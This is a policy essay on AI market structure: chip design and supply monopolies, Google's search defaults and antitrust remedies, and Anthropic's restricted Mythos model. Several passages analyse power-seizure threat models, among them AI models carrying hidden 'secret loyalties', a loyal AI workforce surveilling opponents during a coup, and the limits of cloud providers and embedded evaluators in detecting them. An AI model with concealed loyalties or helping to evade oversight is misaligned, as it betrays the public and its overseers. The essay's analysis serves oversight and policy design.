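Even Google doesn't design TPUs alone. Broadcom has helped to develop them for years, and TSMC manufactures them. Knowledge from Google's TPU work also spreads to other companies, as the bfloat16 number format did.

Anthropic shows that an AI developer can make good use of another company's chips. In October 2025 it announced that it would use up to a million of Google's TPUs, although Google sells a competing model. It also trains Claude on Trainium, Amazon's AI chip. Anthropic's engineers write low-level code for Trainium and advise Amazon on later generations, which amounts to joint design under a contract. OpenAI plans to go further by designing 10 gigawatts of chips around its own models, which Broadcom would develop and deploy. A strict separation rule might forbid OpenAI to own the designs, but Broadcom could own them and still build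 what OpenAI asked for.

DeepSeek needed even less cooperation. It fitted its V3 model to Nvidia chips that it had no part in designing, using 8-bit numbers for much of the training and setting aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for communication. Fitting the model to the chips in this way helped make V3 so cheap to train.

No published test seems to compare the same chip and model under joint and separate ownership. But since OpenAI and Anthropic built frontier models on other companies' chips, any benefit that requires one company to own both is probably small.

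Separating Google's chip and model teams would have some drawbacks, because parts of their work together are hard to arrange by contract. A new chip takes two or three years to develop and is then used for several more, so designers have to guess what models will look like long before anyone trains them. A Google researcher can tell the chip team about a half-finished idea, but a researcher at a separate developer might not share one with a chip company that also supplies competitors.

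Somebody must also pay if the guess is wrong. If a developer asks for circuits suited to a new kind of model and then abandons the idea, an integrated company absorbs the loss, but two separate companies will each want the other to bear it. If the chip succeeds but suits only that developer, the supplier has only one buyer, who can demand a discount once the supplier has spent the money. Companies protect themselves with minimum purchase commitments and shareholdings, but a strict separation rule would ban the shareholdings.

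### A possible gift to Nvidia

TPUs are also the main competitor to the chips of Nvidia, which dominates AI chip sales. If separation weakened TPUs, there would be less competition to supply AI developers with chips.

The danger depends on where a legislature split Google. The charter framework would let Google keep chips and cloud together, so TPUs would still have a very large buyer. They would lose Gemini as a guaranteed customer, however, and a chip costs about the same to design however many Google makes. If a generation cost $2 billion to design, that would add $1,000 to the cost of each chip if Google made 2 million, but $4,000 if it made 500,000. Gemini's new owner would probably keep renting TPUs, since its software already runs on them. Other developers might also rent more TPUs once Google no longer competed with them.

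A rule that also separated chips from cloud would be riskier. The new TPU company would have to compete with Nvidia without data centres of its own, and Google's former cloud business could fill its data centres with Nvidia's chips.

### Defaults, bundles and search data

Separating chips, cloud and models would not take away the power Google also gets from its billions of users. Google can offer them Gemini without persuading each one to try something new.

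The US search case shows how valuable that is. The government sued in 2020, and in August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and search text advertising. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026) argues the government's side of the appeal but draws heavily on Mehta's findings. By 2021 Google was paying browser companies, phone makers and wireless carriers $26.3 billion a year to be the default search engine. This was almost four times its other search costs combined, and more than OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud compute in 2025. In 2020 Google received nearly 90 per cent of American searches and Microsoft's Bing 6 per cent.

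Users can change the default, but they rarely do, and many don't know one exists. Defaults bring Google more searches, and so more data on which results people choose. Google uses that data to improve its search engine, which attracts more users and advertising revenue, and the revenue pays for the next round of defaults. Rivals get fewer searches, so they have less data to improve their search engines and less revenue to pay for defaults. Investors came to regard search as a "no fly zone", and Google could raise the price of text advertisements by 5 to 15 per cent at a time.

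In *Why we’re appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*, Mulholland (2026) responds for Google that people use its search engine "because they want to, not because they’re forced to". She cites testimony from Apple and Mozilla that they chose Google for its quality. Quality and default placement can both explain why people use Google, since users are most likely to keep a default when they have little reason to leave.

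Google has used similar methods for Gemini. In early 2025 it began paying Samsung to preinstall Gemini on phones. It also included Gemini in Workspace subscriptions and raised their price, from $12 to $14 a month for one common business plan. An office that only wanted email then paid for Gemini anyway, so a rival had to persuade that office to pay for a second assistant.

#### The remedies and where they stand

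Mehta declined to make Google sell Chrome, and the government has not appealed that part. He banned exclusive contracts but let Google keep paying for defaults, provided that its partners could choose another default each year. He worried that a ban on payments would hurt the companies that receive them. The government has appealed his decision to allow the payments. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* quotes the states' warning that Google would be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct."

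He also ordered Google to share data with qualified competitors, which can include AI companies that plan to compete in search. The European Union went further in July 2026, when it ordered Google to share search data and open Android to rival AI companies, according to ABC News' *EU forces Google to share search data and open Android* (2026). Gulf Times' *Google required to open up to AI, search engine rivals* (2026) names OpenAI among the companies that would benefit. Google tried to have more than 90 per cent of unique queries removed from the data but failed, according to Rijo's *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (2026).

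| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Search data | One snapshot of index data, plus some data on users' searches | Daily records, with users' approximate region |
| Other access | Search results and text advertisements for five years | Android features for rival AI services |
| Limits | Results for at most 40 per cent of a rival's queries in the first year, then fewer | Five years of data, at prices based on cost |
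| Position in late 2026 | Both sides appealing | Data licences due to start in January 2027 |

MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling* (2026) reports that the American remedies took effect on 3 February 2026, but that Google had shared no data by May because the technical committee had not settled the licence terms, privacy safeguards or criteria for competitors. Google has since told the trial court that enforcers want measures beyond the court's order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. The appeals court had not scheduled a hearing by 21 October, although Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides had asked for one to be held as early as 9 December.

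In September 2026, a second American judge, Leonie Brinkema, refused to break up Google's advertising technology business, which she had also found to be an illegal monopoly. In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, Vaheesan (2026) complains that both judges left Google with the means to keep excluding rivals. His employer, the Open Markets Institute, had supported the government in both cases.

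The European order supports Narechania and Sitaraman's point that access rules are harder to enforce than separation. Companies that license Google's data must pass external audits, but DuckDuckGo, a rival search engine, objects that nobody outside Google will audit the cost and filtering figures Google reports (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*).

### Gemini inside the iPhone

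Apple's use of Gemini shows how a model can reach a competitor's customers without common ownership. In June 2026 Apple announced a new version of Siri, its voice assistant, built with Google's technology. Lovejoy (2026) explains in *Siri AI is powered by Gemini models, but is not Gemini* that Siri runs on Gemini models but isn't the Gemini product Google offers. It carries Apple's name, and many users may never know that Google was involved.

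Bloomberg reported in November 2025 that Apple planned to pay Google about $1 billion a year for Gemini. In 2022, Google paid Apple $20 billion to be the default search engine in Safari. Judge Mehta found that those payments discouraged Apple from building its own search engine. Access to a good model at a modest price could similarly discourage Apple from building a frontier model, which would leave one fewer independent developer.

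Olson (2026) warns in *Apple is handing AI power to its rival Google* that Apple's dependence on Google gives Google leverage. Apple has leverage too, because it controls the phone and could switch to another model, though replacing one that runs throughout an operating system would take time. Google should also learn little from what people tell Siri if Apple runs the models on its own servers and devices, as the two companies said in January 2026 it would.

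Joux (2026), in *Apple s’associe à Alphabet pour intégrer Gemini aux iPhone*, points out that Apple's deal with Alphabet puts Gemini on both major phone systems, Android and iOS. Two competing phone systems still limit market power better than one would, but a secret loyalty in Gemini could now affect both. Apple can test the model's answers before release, but it would struggle to find a loyalty that affected them only in rare circumstances.

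### What users and data would add to a seizure of power

Google's payments for default placement and its product bundles mostly add to its market power. They bring in revenue that can buy chips, but they don't give Google a capability that a government couldn't withstand. Search logs have limited use in training a model to hack or design weapons, since developers now train those skills mainly on problems with checkable answers.

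Personal data is different, because a plotter could use it directly. Google stores people's emails, documents, photographs and searches. A loyal AI workforce could read them to identify officers in debt, officials who might resist and journalists close to discovering the plan. In 1989 the East German secret police needed about 90,000 staff and even more informants to watch 16 million people. AI could do much of that work without people who might leak it. Google would still have the emails if it shared anonymised search records with competitors.

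Influence over what people read would matter most in the first hours of a coup. A company that controls search results, YouTube and phone notifications could announce that the coup had already succeeded, as plotters once did from captured radio stations, and hide videos of troops refusing orders. Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson reported in 2015 that biased search rankings moved the preferences of undecided voters by 20 per cent or more in experiments in the United States and India. Their participants had little other information, so the effect in a real election would probably be smaller. Other media could expose the bias over months, but might not have time to do so during a coup.

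Android adds a more direct form of control, because Google can send software to phones automatically. Whoever controlled the updates could disable opponents' phones or read their messages. At present they would need help from engineers, who might refuse, and security researchers would probably find the malicious code fairly soon. With an AI workforce, they would no longer need those engineers, and they might need the code to go undetected for only a day.

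Separating models from these channels may do more good than separating chips from cloud, because it would put another owner between a plotter and the public. The charter framework's ban on search and social media would separate Search, and probably YouTube, from Gemini, but it doesn't mention phone operating systems. Unless a bill covered them, the company that kept Gemini could also keep Android.

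## ASML, TSMC and Nvidia: chip-supply monopolies that separation leaves in place

Google's TPUs compete with Nvidia's chips, but TSMC manufactures both, and it needs machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can build. No AI developer or cloud company owns Nvidia, TSMC or ASML, so a law that separated chips, cloud and models would leave these three monopolies almost unchanged.

### The steps in making an AI chip

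Nvidia's engineers spend years designing a chip, using software that comes mostly from three companies. Nvidia has no factories, so it sends the design to TSMC, a foundry (a company that makes chips to other companies' designs). TSMC builds the circuits in many layers on a silicon disc, projecting patterns of light onto it. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. ASML, Nikon and Canon all make these projectors, known as lithography machines, but the OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* (2025) reports that only ASML has managed to sell EUV ones.

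The chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that deliver data fast enough to keep the processor busy. TSMC mounts the processor and the memory side by side on a shared base, a step called advanced packaging.

| Step | Leading company | Share | Home country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens | 74% together (2025) | Mainly United States |
| AI chip design | Nvidia | About 86% (2025) | United States |
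| EUV lithography | ASML | 100% | Netherlands |
| Contract chipmaking, all types | TSMC | 72.5% (second quarter of 2026) | Taiwan |
| Contract chipmaking, most advanced | TSMC | About 90% (2024) | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix | About 57% (2025) | South Korea |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | About 90% (2025) | Taiwan |

TSMC's 72.5 per cent market share is a record, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026) puts its nearest rivals, Samsung at 5.9 per cent and China's SMIC at 5.4 per cent. The figure for the most advanced chips comes from the OECD, and the rest come from Akimitsu.

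Two of these shares are misleading for AI. TSMC's 72.5 per cent includes chips for phones and televisions, and the company said in 2024 that 99 per cent of the world's AI accelerators used its technology. Nvidia's 86 per cent probably measures sales. It can't be a share of computing power, because Google's TPUs alone provide nearly a fifth of that.

### What separation would change

Nvidia might have to give up its own models and Hugging Face, a model-sharing website that, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), it has agreed to buy. ASML might have to sell its stake of about 11 per cent in Mistral, a French AI developer. TSMC would not have to give up anything, and the market shares in the table would not change.

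A stricter rule might separate fabrication from packaging, but this would turn one monopolist into two. Economists have known since the 1950s that two monopolists in a row can be worse for customers than one. Suppose customers would buy 100 − *P* chips at a price of *P*, and making them costs nothing. A single monopolist earns most by charging 50 and selling 50 chips. If the fabricator and packager are separate monopolists, the fabricator charges the packager 50, the packager raises the price to 75, and customers buy only 25 chips.

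Competition authorities could instead try to break up the monopolists. Akimitsu argues that antitrust can't reach the most concentrated layers, because they are foreign or state-controlled and merger review can't create a second ASML. This is true of ASML, but American authorities could sue Nvidia.

Separation could even protect the monopolies. A new chip factory costs billions of dollars and takes years to build, so the most likely entrants are companies that already make a lot of money from technology. Elon Musk plans to build a factory called Terafab. A rule that made SpaceX choose between Grok and chips could remove one of TSMC's few potential competitors.

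The rule would still help in one way, by stopping Nvidia from becoming a frontier developer with priority access to its own chips. If the world's stock of AI compute tripled in a year, as it did in 2025, and Nvidia supplied 70 per cent of the new compute, it could hold 11 per cent of the total by keeping about a quarter of its output that year. That is as large a share as OpenAI used at the end of 2025. At autumn 2026 sales levels, keeping those chips would cost Nvidia about $27 billion in revenue every three months, and it would still need data centres, electricity and more researchers.

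Nvidia doesn't seem to be keeping its chips for itself. *Nvidia grappling with internal compute needs amid GPU shortages* (Liang, 2026) reports that Nvidia was short of chips for its own operations in July, while TSMC complained that AI chips were too expensive for its own use. TSMC makes the chips, but its customers own the designs. ASML is even further from being able to train a model, since its machines only print circuits.

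### Prices and refusals

Nvidia's accounts show its market power. In the three months to 25 October 2026, it reported revenue of $115.8 billion and a gross margin of 74.8 per cent, so it sold its products for about four times what they cost to make. After paying for research and overheads, it kept 67 cents of every dollar of revenue as operating profit. TSMC has become more explicit about its bargaining power, according to *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026). Even Samsung has raised its prices for advanced chips while losing market share, according to *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王* (蘇, 2026).

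A supplier's power to refuse can be much greater than its power to raise prices. Akimitsu uses a standard result about costs to explain why. If *C* is the cost of a product, *p* is the price of one input and θ is that input's share of the cost, then

∂ ln *C* / ∂ ln *p* = θ

If an input makes up 0.1 per cent of a chip's cost, a 50 per cent rise in its price would add only about 0.05 per cent to the total. But without that input, the manufacturer may not be able to make the chip. Gallium, a metal used in some chips, is a tiny part of their cost, and China produces about 99 per cent of the world's primary supply. China began to require export licences for gallium in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024, although it suspended the ban a year later.

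### Whether Nvidia chooses who stays at the frontier

In August 2026 Nvidia told analysts that it expected revenue to grow by about 70 per cent in the following year, although its customers' forecasts pointed to a doubling. Martin (2026), in *What Nvidia’s Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania*, explains that Nvidia's suppliers, above all the memory makers, couldn't keep up. Analysts expected revenue of $411 billion for the current year. On that basis Nvidia would supply $699 billion of products against demand of $822 billion, a shortfall of

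(822 − 699) / 822 ≈ 15%

When Nvidia can't fill all its orders, its influence over frontier AI development depends on how it shares out the shortfall. If it could supply only 85 per cent of the chips ordered and cut every order by the same proportion, the ranking of the leading developers would hardly change. But it could also fill every other order in full and send nothing to a customer that accounted for 15 per cent of the total.

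Outsiders know little about how Nvidia allocates its chips. Jensen Huang, whose resignation as chief executive Nvidia announced in November 2026, closely monitored how cloud companies' allocations were decided, according to The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia*. Wallstreetcn reports that Huang said he disclosed supply figures so that customers, who received far less than they wanted, wouldn't suspect him of short-changing them. In 2024 Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, described a dinner at which he and Elon Musk had begged Huang for more chips, which suggests that Nvidia didn't follow a fixed formula.

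Nvidia's allocation of chips can hurt a cloud company. According to a British investigation cited by the OECD, one provider lowered its forecast of AI revenue for 2025, largely because Nvidia had delivered chips late.

Nvidia's sales have also shifted towards smaller buyers. According to secwatch.observer's figures, customers other than the largest cloud companies provided 44 per cent of its data-centre revenue in autumn 2026, up from about 31 per cent a year earlier. Nvidia may have steered chips towards these customers, since it has invested in several of them and most don't design competing chips. Alternatively, the largest cloud companies may have wanted fewer Nvidia chips. *Jensen Huang Was Allegedly Making Graphics Cards Hard to Obtain on Purpose* (Tangermann, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that Nvidia's prices had driven some of the largest cloud companies to look elsewhere,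 so Huang financed smaller customers to absorb a large coming increase in supply.

That report led to speculation, based on weak evidence, that Nvidia had faked the shortage to keep prices high. Nvidia raised its commitments to buy supplies from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter, which it would be unlikely to do if it wanted fewer chips on the market. A glut is still possible, and it would take away most of Nvidia's power to choose among customers.

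None of these examples shows Nvidia forcing a developer out of frontier AI. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all have other sources of chips. Nvidia can slow a developer down or cost it money, and it may have more power over newcomers, which can't afford to design their own chips. TSMC would be a much greater threat to an established developer because it makes chips for Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. There seems to be no public case of TSMC cutting off an AI developer on its own initiative.

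### How governments use the suppliers

Governments have often made these companies refuse customers. The United States claims authority over some goods made abroad with American technology. TSMC can't make advanced chips without American equipment, so when Washington tightened the rule in 2020, TSMC stopped supplying Huawei, the Chinese electronics company. Since October 2022 the United States has also restricted exports of Nvidia's best AI chips to China.

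After American lobbying, the Dutch government let ASML's licence to send an EUV machine to China lapse in 2019, and ASML has never delivered one there. In September 2023 the Netherlands began requiring licences for some older machines. The US government also has some direct leverage over ASML, because an ASML subsidiary in San Diego makes the company's light sources. Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its export control list in June 2025.

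These controls have limited how much compute China has, but they haven't stopped its developers from following the leaders. Many of the best open models, which trail the closed ones by only a few months, are Chinese. The controls also gave Chinese buyers a reason to support domestic suppliers. Huawei had an estimated 28 per cent of China's AI chip market in 2025, against Nvidia's 54 per cent, according to the OECD. Nvidia assumed no sales of data-centre compute to China in its forecast in November 2026.

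Shortages can reinforce export controls. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China's massive $70 billion GPU order* describes a report that Nvidia lacked the supplies to fill Chinese orders even for a chip designed to comply with them.

Export licences also give a government something to bargain with. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for licences. A president could also demand a promise to supply a favoured developer first. More directly, a president might try to control the order in which AI chips are supplied by using the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 so that presidents could put military orders ahead of civilian ones.

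### A point of capture or an independent check

A monopoly supplier makes it easier to control AI through the state. A president could cut off several developers from new chips with the cooperation of Nvidia alone, but would have to pressure every supplier if there were ten equally good chip designers. Evidence of this danger would include officials directing chips to some American developers over others, or granting licences in return for political favours. If Nvidia supplied companies it held shares in before customers that had ordered earlier and had data centres ready, that would suggest it was using its control over supply to benefit its own investments.

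But a supplier that no AI company controls could also stop an AI company from growing. The customer would struggle to find another source, so the third condition is easier to meet here than in the cloud. A second ASML would lower prices but weaken this check. The best evidence that the suppliers can act independently would be if they refused a large customer, or their own government, and lost a lot of money by doing so. An allocation rule that outsiders could inspect would also help.

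So far, the evidence points more towards capture by governments than by AI developers. The best-documented refusals followed government restrictions, and no AI developer seems to control any of the three suppliers. Restrictions take longer when several governments are involved. The Dutch restrictions on older machines took effect eleven months after the American rules of October 2022, though the Netherlands eventually agreed to much of what Washington wanted.

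The suppliers are also in a poor position to notice a plot. ASML sells to TSMC, which makes chips for Nvidia, whose chips go to cloud companies, which rent them to developers. In October 2024 TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, after a chip it had made for Sophgo turned out to match one inside a processor from Huawei, which TSMC is forbidden to supply. If TSMC can't tell when its chips are going to Huawei, it has little chance of detecting a secret loyalty in a model that runs on them.

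Even a well-informed refusal would mainly affect future growth. After a year without new chips, a developer whose compute had been quadrupling every year would have a quarter of what it had planned, but it could keep using everything it already had. A refusal by ASML would take effect more slowly, because TSMC already owns many EUV machines.

A supplier with remote control over its products could cut off a customer immediately. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that ASML could remotely disable TSMC's EUV machines if China invaded Taiwan. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips had no such "kill switch" and shouldn't have one. A switch would let Nvidia stop a plot already under way, but a president who controlled Nvidia could use it to shut down every developer except his own.

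## Claude Mythos Preview: a powerful model used without general release

In early 2026 Anthropic rented nearly all its compute, so a separation rule would have required it to change little. It still built a model it considered too risky to sell to the public, and its staff used an early version for about six weeks before the public heard of the model.

That model was Claude Mythos Preview. In the system card, a safety report that accompanies a model, Anthropic described a "striking leap" in test scores over its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tests can measure. Anthropic had trained Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model, but a model that understands complicated software well enough to rewrite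 it can also find its security flaws.

Anthropic decided against general release because of this jump in ability. Instead, it gave the model to members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations look for flaws in important software so that the flaws can be fixed before attackers find them. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

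| Date in 2026 | Who could use Mythos Preview or its successors |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff (an early version) |
| Early April | About 50 outside organisations as well |
| 2 June | Anthropic announces access for about 150 more, in over 15 countries |
| 9 June | The public, through Fable 5, which has safeguards; existing partners get Mythos 5, which lacks some of them |
| 12 June | No customers, after a US government order |
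| Later in June or after | Some American organisations regain Mythos 5, with government approval |
| November | The public, through Fable 5.2; vetted organisations, through Mythos 5.2 |

The February date comes from *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of the system card. The public waited three and a half months from then for a model of this class, and is still waiting for the full version. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but that Fable's safeguards block or limit its work in risky areas such as hacking and biology.

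The government order shows how a restriction can concentrate access further. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and in response Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it believed officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It said the flaws found this way were minor and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. By Anthropic's description, the order didn't cover American employees. A government could use an order like this to take a model away from everybody except the developer's remaining staff, then choose which organisations got it back.

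Competitors caught up within months. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scored 61 per cent on a hacking test in Anthropic's own comparison, against 61.7 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 76.3 per cent for Mythos 5.2. The two companies' models attempted different tasks, so the scores are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that OpenAI was about one release behind. Epoch AI estimated in the spring that open models were four months behind the best closed ones. If that gap held, open models would have reached Mythos Preview's general level in about August, though their hacking skills might have taken longer.

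### The weakness in HAWK

A digital signature lets a computer check that a message or software update comes from its supposed sender. HAWK is a signature scheme designed to withstand attacks by future quantum computers. The international team behind it included researchers at Leiden University and the Dutch institute Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica, according to the university's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). The US standards agency, NIST, was considering HAWK as a standard, and the scheme had survived two years of expert review.

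Mythos Preview found a way to halve the effective key strength of the cryptographic scheme HAWK in about 60 hours, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). It worked with one researcher, who mostly managed the project and wasn't an expert in that branch of cryptography. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected number of steps needed to recover a secret key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remained impractical to break, and nobody had put HAWK into use. Its designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published the result.

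The work cost about $100,000. Many intelligence agencies and criminal gangs could have paid that, but they couldn't buy access to the model. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June, gave the US government and industry partners advance copies of its research, and published on 28 July. For several weeks, a small group knew that a candidate for a national standard was much weaker than experts believed. A less scrupulous developer could have said nothing, waited for governments to adopt the standard, and looked for a better attack in the meantime.

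The HAWK result alone is far from a decisive capability, but it shows how little outsiders can learn about a restricted model from what its developer sells. Even when the developer is open, outsiders may struggle to judge a claim about the model. Anthropic also reported that Mythos Preview had improved an attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The model found the improvement in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to be confident it was correct. A government might not have that long to check a similar warning in an emergency.

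### Almost no market share

A competition authority that ranked models by sales would hardly have noticed Mythos Preview. If its users had paid for all $100 million of the free usage credits within a year, that would have been about 0.15 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, which was running at $65 billion a year in July according to Financial Times figures quoted by Willison (2026). But the credits brought in no revenue, and use of a model by Anthropic's own staff doesn't count as a sale.

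Ordinary customers often have little use for the best model anyway. According to the same Financial Times report, from August, Anthropic's best model was struggling to attract users while cheaper tools did well. Usage figures mostly reflect the choices of customers such as an office that wants its meetings summarised, which has no reason to pay extra for a model that can find weaknesses in cryptography. Somebody who wanted to break into a defence ministry would have good reason to pay extra, and would care very little about the price.

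### Using the best model at home

Internal deployment lets a developer benefit from a model without selling it. Staff can use it to build its successor, to search their own company's or others' software for flaws, and to get advice on winning a contract, handling a regulator or responding to a rival. The chief executive decides who can use the model and for what, so the exclusive-access threat can arise even in a company that faces plenty of competition.

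Anthropic has published more than most developers about how it uses its models internally. It estimated that Claude led under 1 per cent of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. Anthropic's own models rated the work on a scale that Epoch AI developed. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story, adds that Claude collaborated with people on more than 90 per cent of the research work but wasn't fully autonomous in any part measured. At any one time in August, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform. Automatic screening blocked about one in 47,000 of their actions, or over 21,000 out of more than a billion decisions that month.

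The 26 per cent figure should be treated with some caution, because "leading" a piece of work is a matter of judgement and the judges were Anthropic's own models. METR (2026) had already reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. Experts also disagree about how large a productivity gain would double Anthropic's overall progress. Anthropic estimated that it would need roughly ten times the gain it had observed, while Redwood Research guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that speeding up staff's work about fivefold would be enough.

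Still, the direction is clear, and it matters for concentration of power even if the true figure is 15 per cent. When Claude can lead a researcher's work, a chief executive no longer needs that person's cooperation, and the company has one fewer person who might notice something odd in the next model's training data.

### What a landlord can see

Anthropic's cloud providers could have refused to support this work, but they would have needed a reason to.

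A cloud company knows how many chips a developer has reserved, how busy they are, how much electricity they draw and how much data moves between them. Lennart Heim and colleagues argued in 2024 that providers could use this sort of information to recognise large training runs. It is much less useful for working out what a finished model is doing. Thirty thousand agents would be running inference whether they were working on a secret project or answering customers' questions, and the company couldn't tell which from their electricity use. A developer can also encrypt its data, on some chips even during processing.

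A company renting computing power to Anthropic would not have noticed a project as small as HAWK. Anthropic spent about $9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or roughly $124 million every 60 hours. The $100,000 spent on HAWK is less than a thousandth of that.

Contracts also limit how closely a cloud provider may monitor its customers. Amazon's standard customer agreement says that Amazon won't access or use customers' content except as necessary to provide the service or comply with the law. Amazon may suspend a customer whose activity poses a security risk to others, but it has to find out about the activity first. Anthropic negotiates its own terms, and a developer with valuable secrets will usually ask for more privacy than the standard contract offers. Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit in 2025 after journalists reported what the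 unit was doing.

Anthropic's cloud providers knew quite a lot about Mythos Preview because Anthropic gave them access to it, not because they owned the data centres. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were Glasswing partners, and they also offered the model through their clouds to other organisations that Anthropic had approved. AWS later offered Mythos 5 to a small group of customers in the same way (AWS, 2026). Anthropic let the cloud companies test these models, but they had no right to test the next one while Anthropic was still using it privately.

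The company that owns the data center building has little idea what Anthropic is doing, but Anthropic can see far more of what its own customers do. By default, it keeps their prompts to its Mythos models, and the models' responses, for 30 days to monitor safety. It could therefore learn about flaws in their software.

#### Owning the data centre instead

Google, Meta and SpaceXAI get most or all of their compute from data centres that their parent companies own, so no outside cloud provider has even a limited view of how they use that compute. Separation would give an outside company a record of how much compute each developer used. It would also stop Anthropic from moving its most sensitive work into its own data centres.

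That record would be more useful if the law also required developers to report how they use their compute. Suppose a developer tells a regulator that it has 1 million H100e and uses a third of them for internal research, but the records of the companies it rents from add up to 1.4 million. The regulator could then ask what the other 400,000 were being used for. An integrated company could falsify both sets of records. This seems to be the best argument for separation here, though a legislature could get much of the same benefit by having independent auditors count the chips.

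### Looking inside the developer

Reporting duties address the problem more directly, and California already has some. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to explain publicly how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of those assessments, normally every three months. The law protects employees who report a serious danger.

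But it would probably miss a well-organised plot. The act's definition of catastrophic risk covers help with weapons of mass destruction, models that escape their developer's control, and cyberattacks or serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. If a chief executive directed an obedient model to hack the army's computers, the model would have human oversight, so the attack would not fit the last category. The summaries are also confidential, and the company writes them itself. The European Union's AI Act is even weaker on this point, because its duties for general-purpose models mainly apply once a company puts a model on the market.

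Outside evaluators can check what a company writes. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can remove confidential information. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's first investigation of this kind lasted eleven weeks, took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included interviews with around 15 employees. METR received free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

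In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but disagreed with the company in that it thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A cloud company could not have reached that conclusion from a record of chip use.

But the access had serious limits. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers speed up. That reason is believable, and it would get stronger if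 separation led to more competition.

METR was also checking whether research had sped up, not looking for a conspiracy. Two or three people might notice a steep rise in what Claude can do, but they would be much less likely to find a secret loyalty that somebody had deliberately hidden among 30,000 agents. Anthropic had also invited the evaluators in. A company with something to hide could stop inviting them, unless the law required it to give them access.

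OpenAI announced a broader arrangement in November 2026, with four embedded assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Four organisations are harder to fool or pressure than one, and they have different skills. Goodfire, for instance, studies the internal workings of models, where it might find a hidden loyalty. METR now works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it can compare them, but a plotter who compromised METR would disable a check on both developers.

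These evaluators can only warn people. If METR became convinced that Anthropic's leaders were about to misuse a model, it would need a regulator, a court or Anthropic's own board to stop them. A cloud company can stop a developer, but it doesn't know when it should. A law could let an evaluator's warning trigger a review and allow a court to order cloud companies to cut off the developer's compute. A separately owned cloud company would be more useful carrying out such orders than trying to discover a plot by itself.

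### Sharing access without releasing everything

Glasswing is already a form of shared access. Organisations that maintain important software can find flaws before attackers do, and Anthropic's leaders cannot exploit any flaw that has been fixed. The partners include some of Anthropic's largest competitors, who would quickly complain if they found Anthropic abusing its lead.

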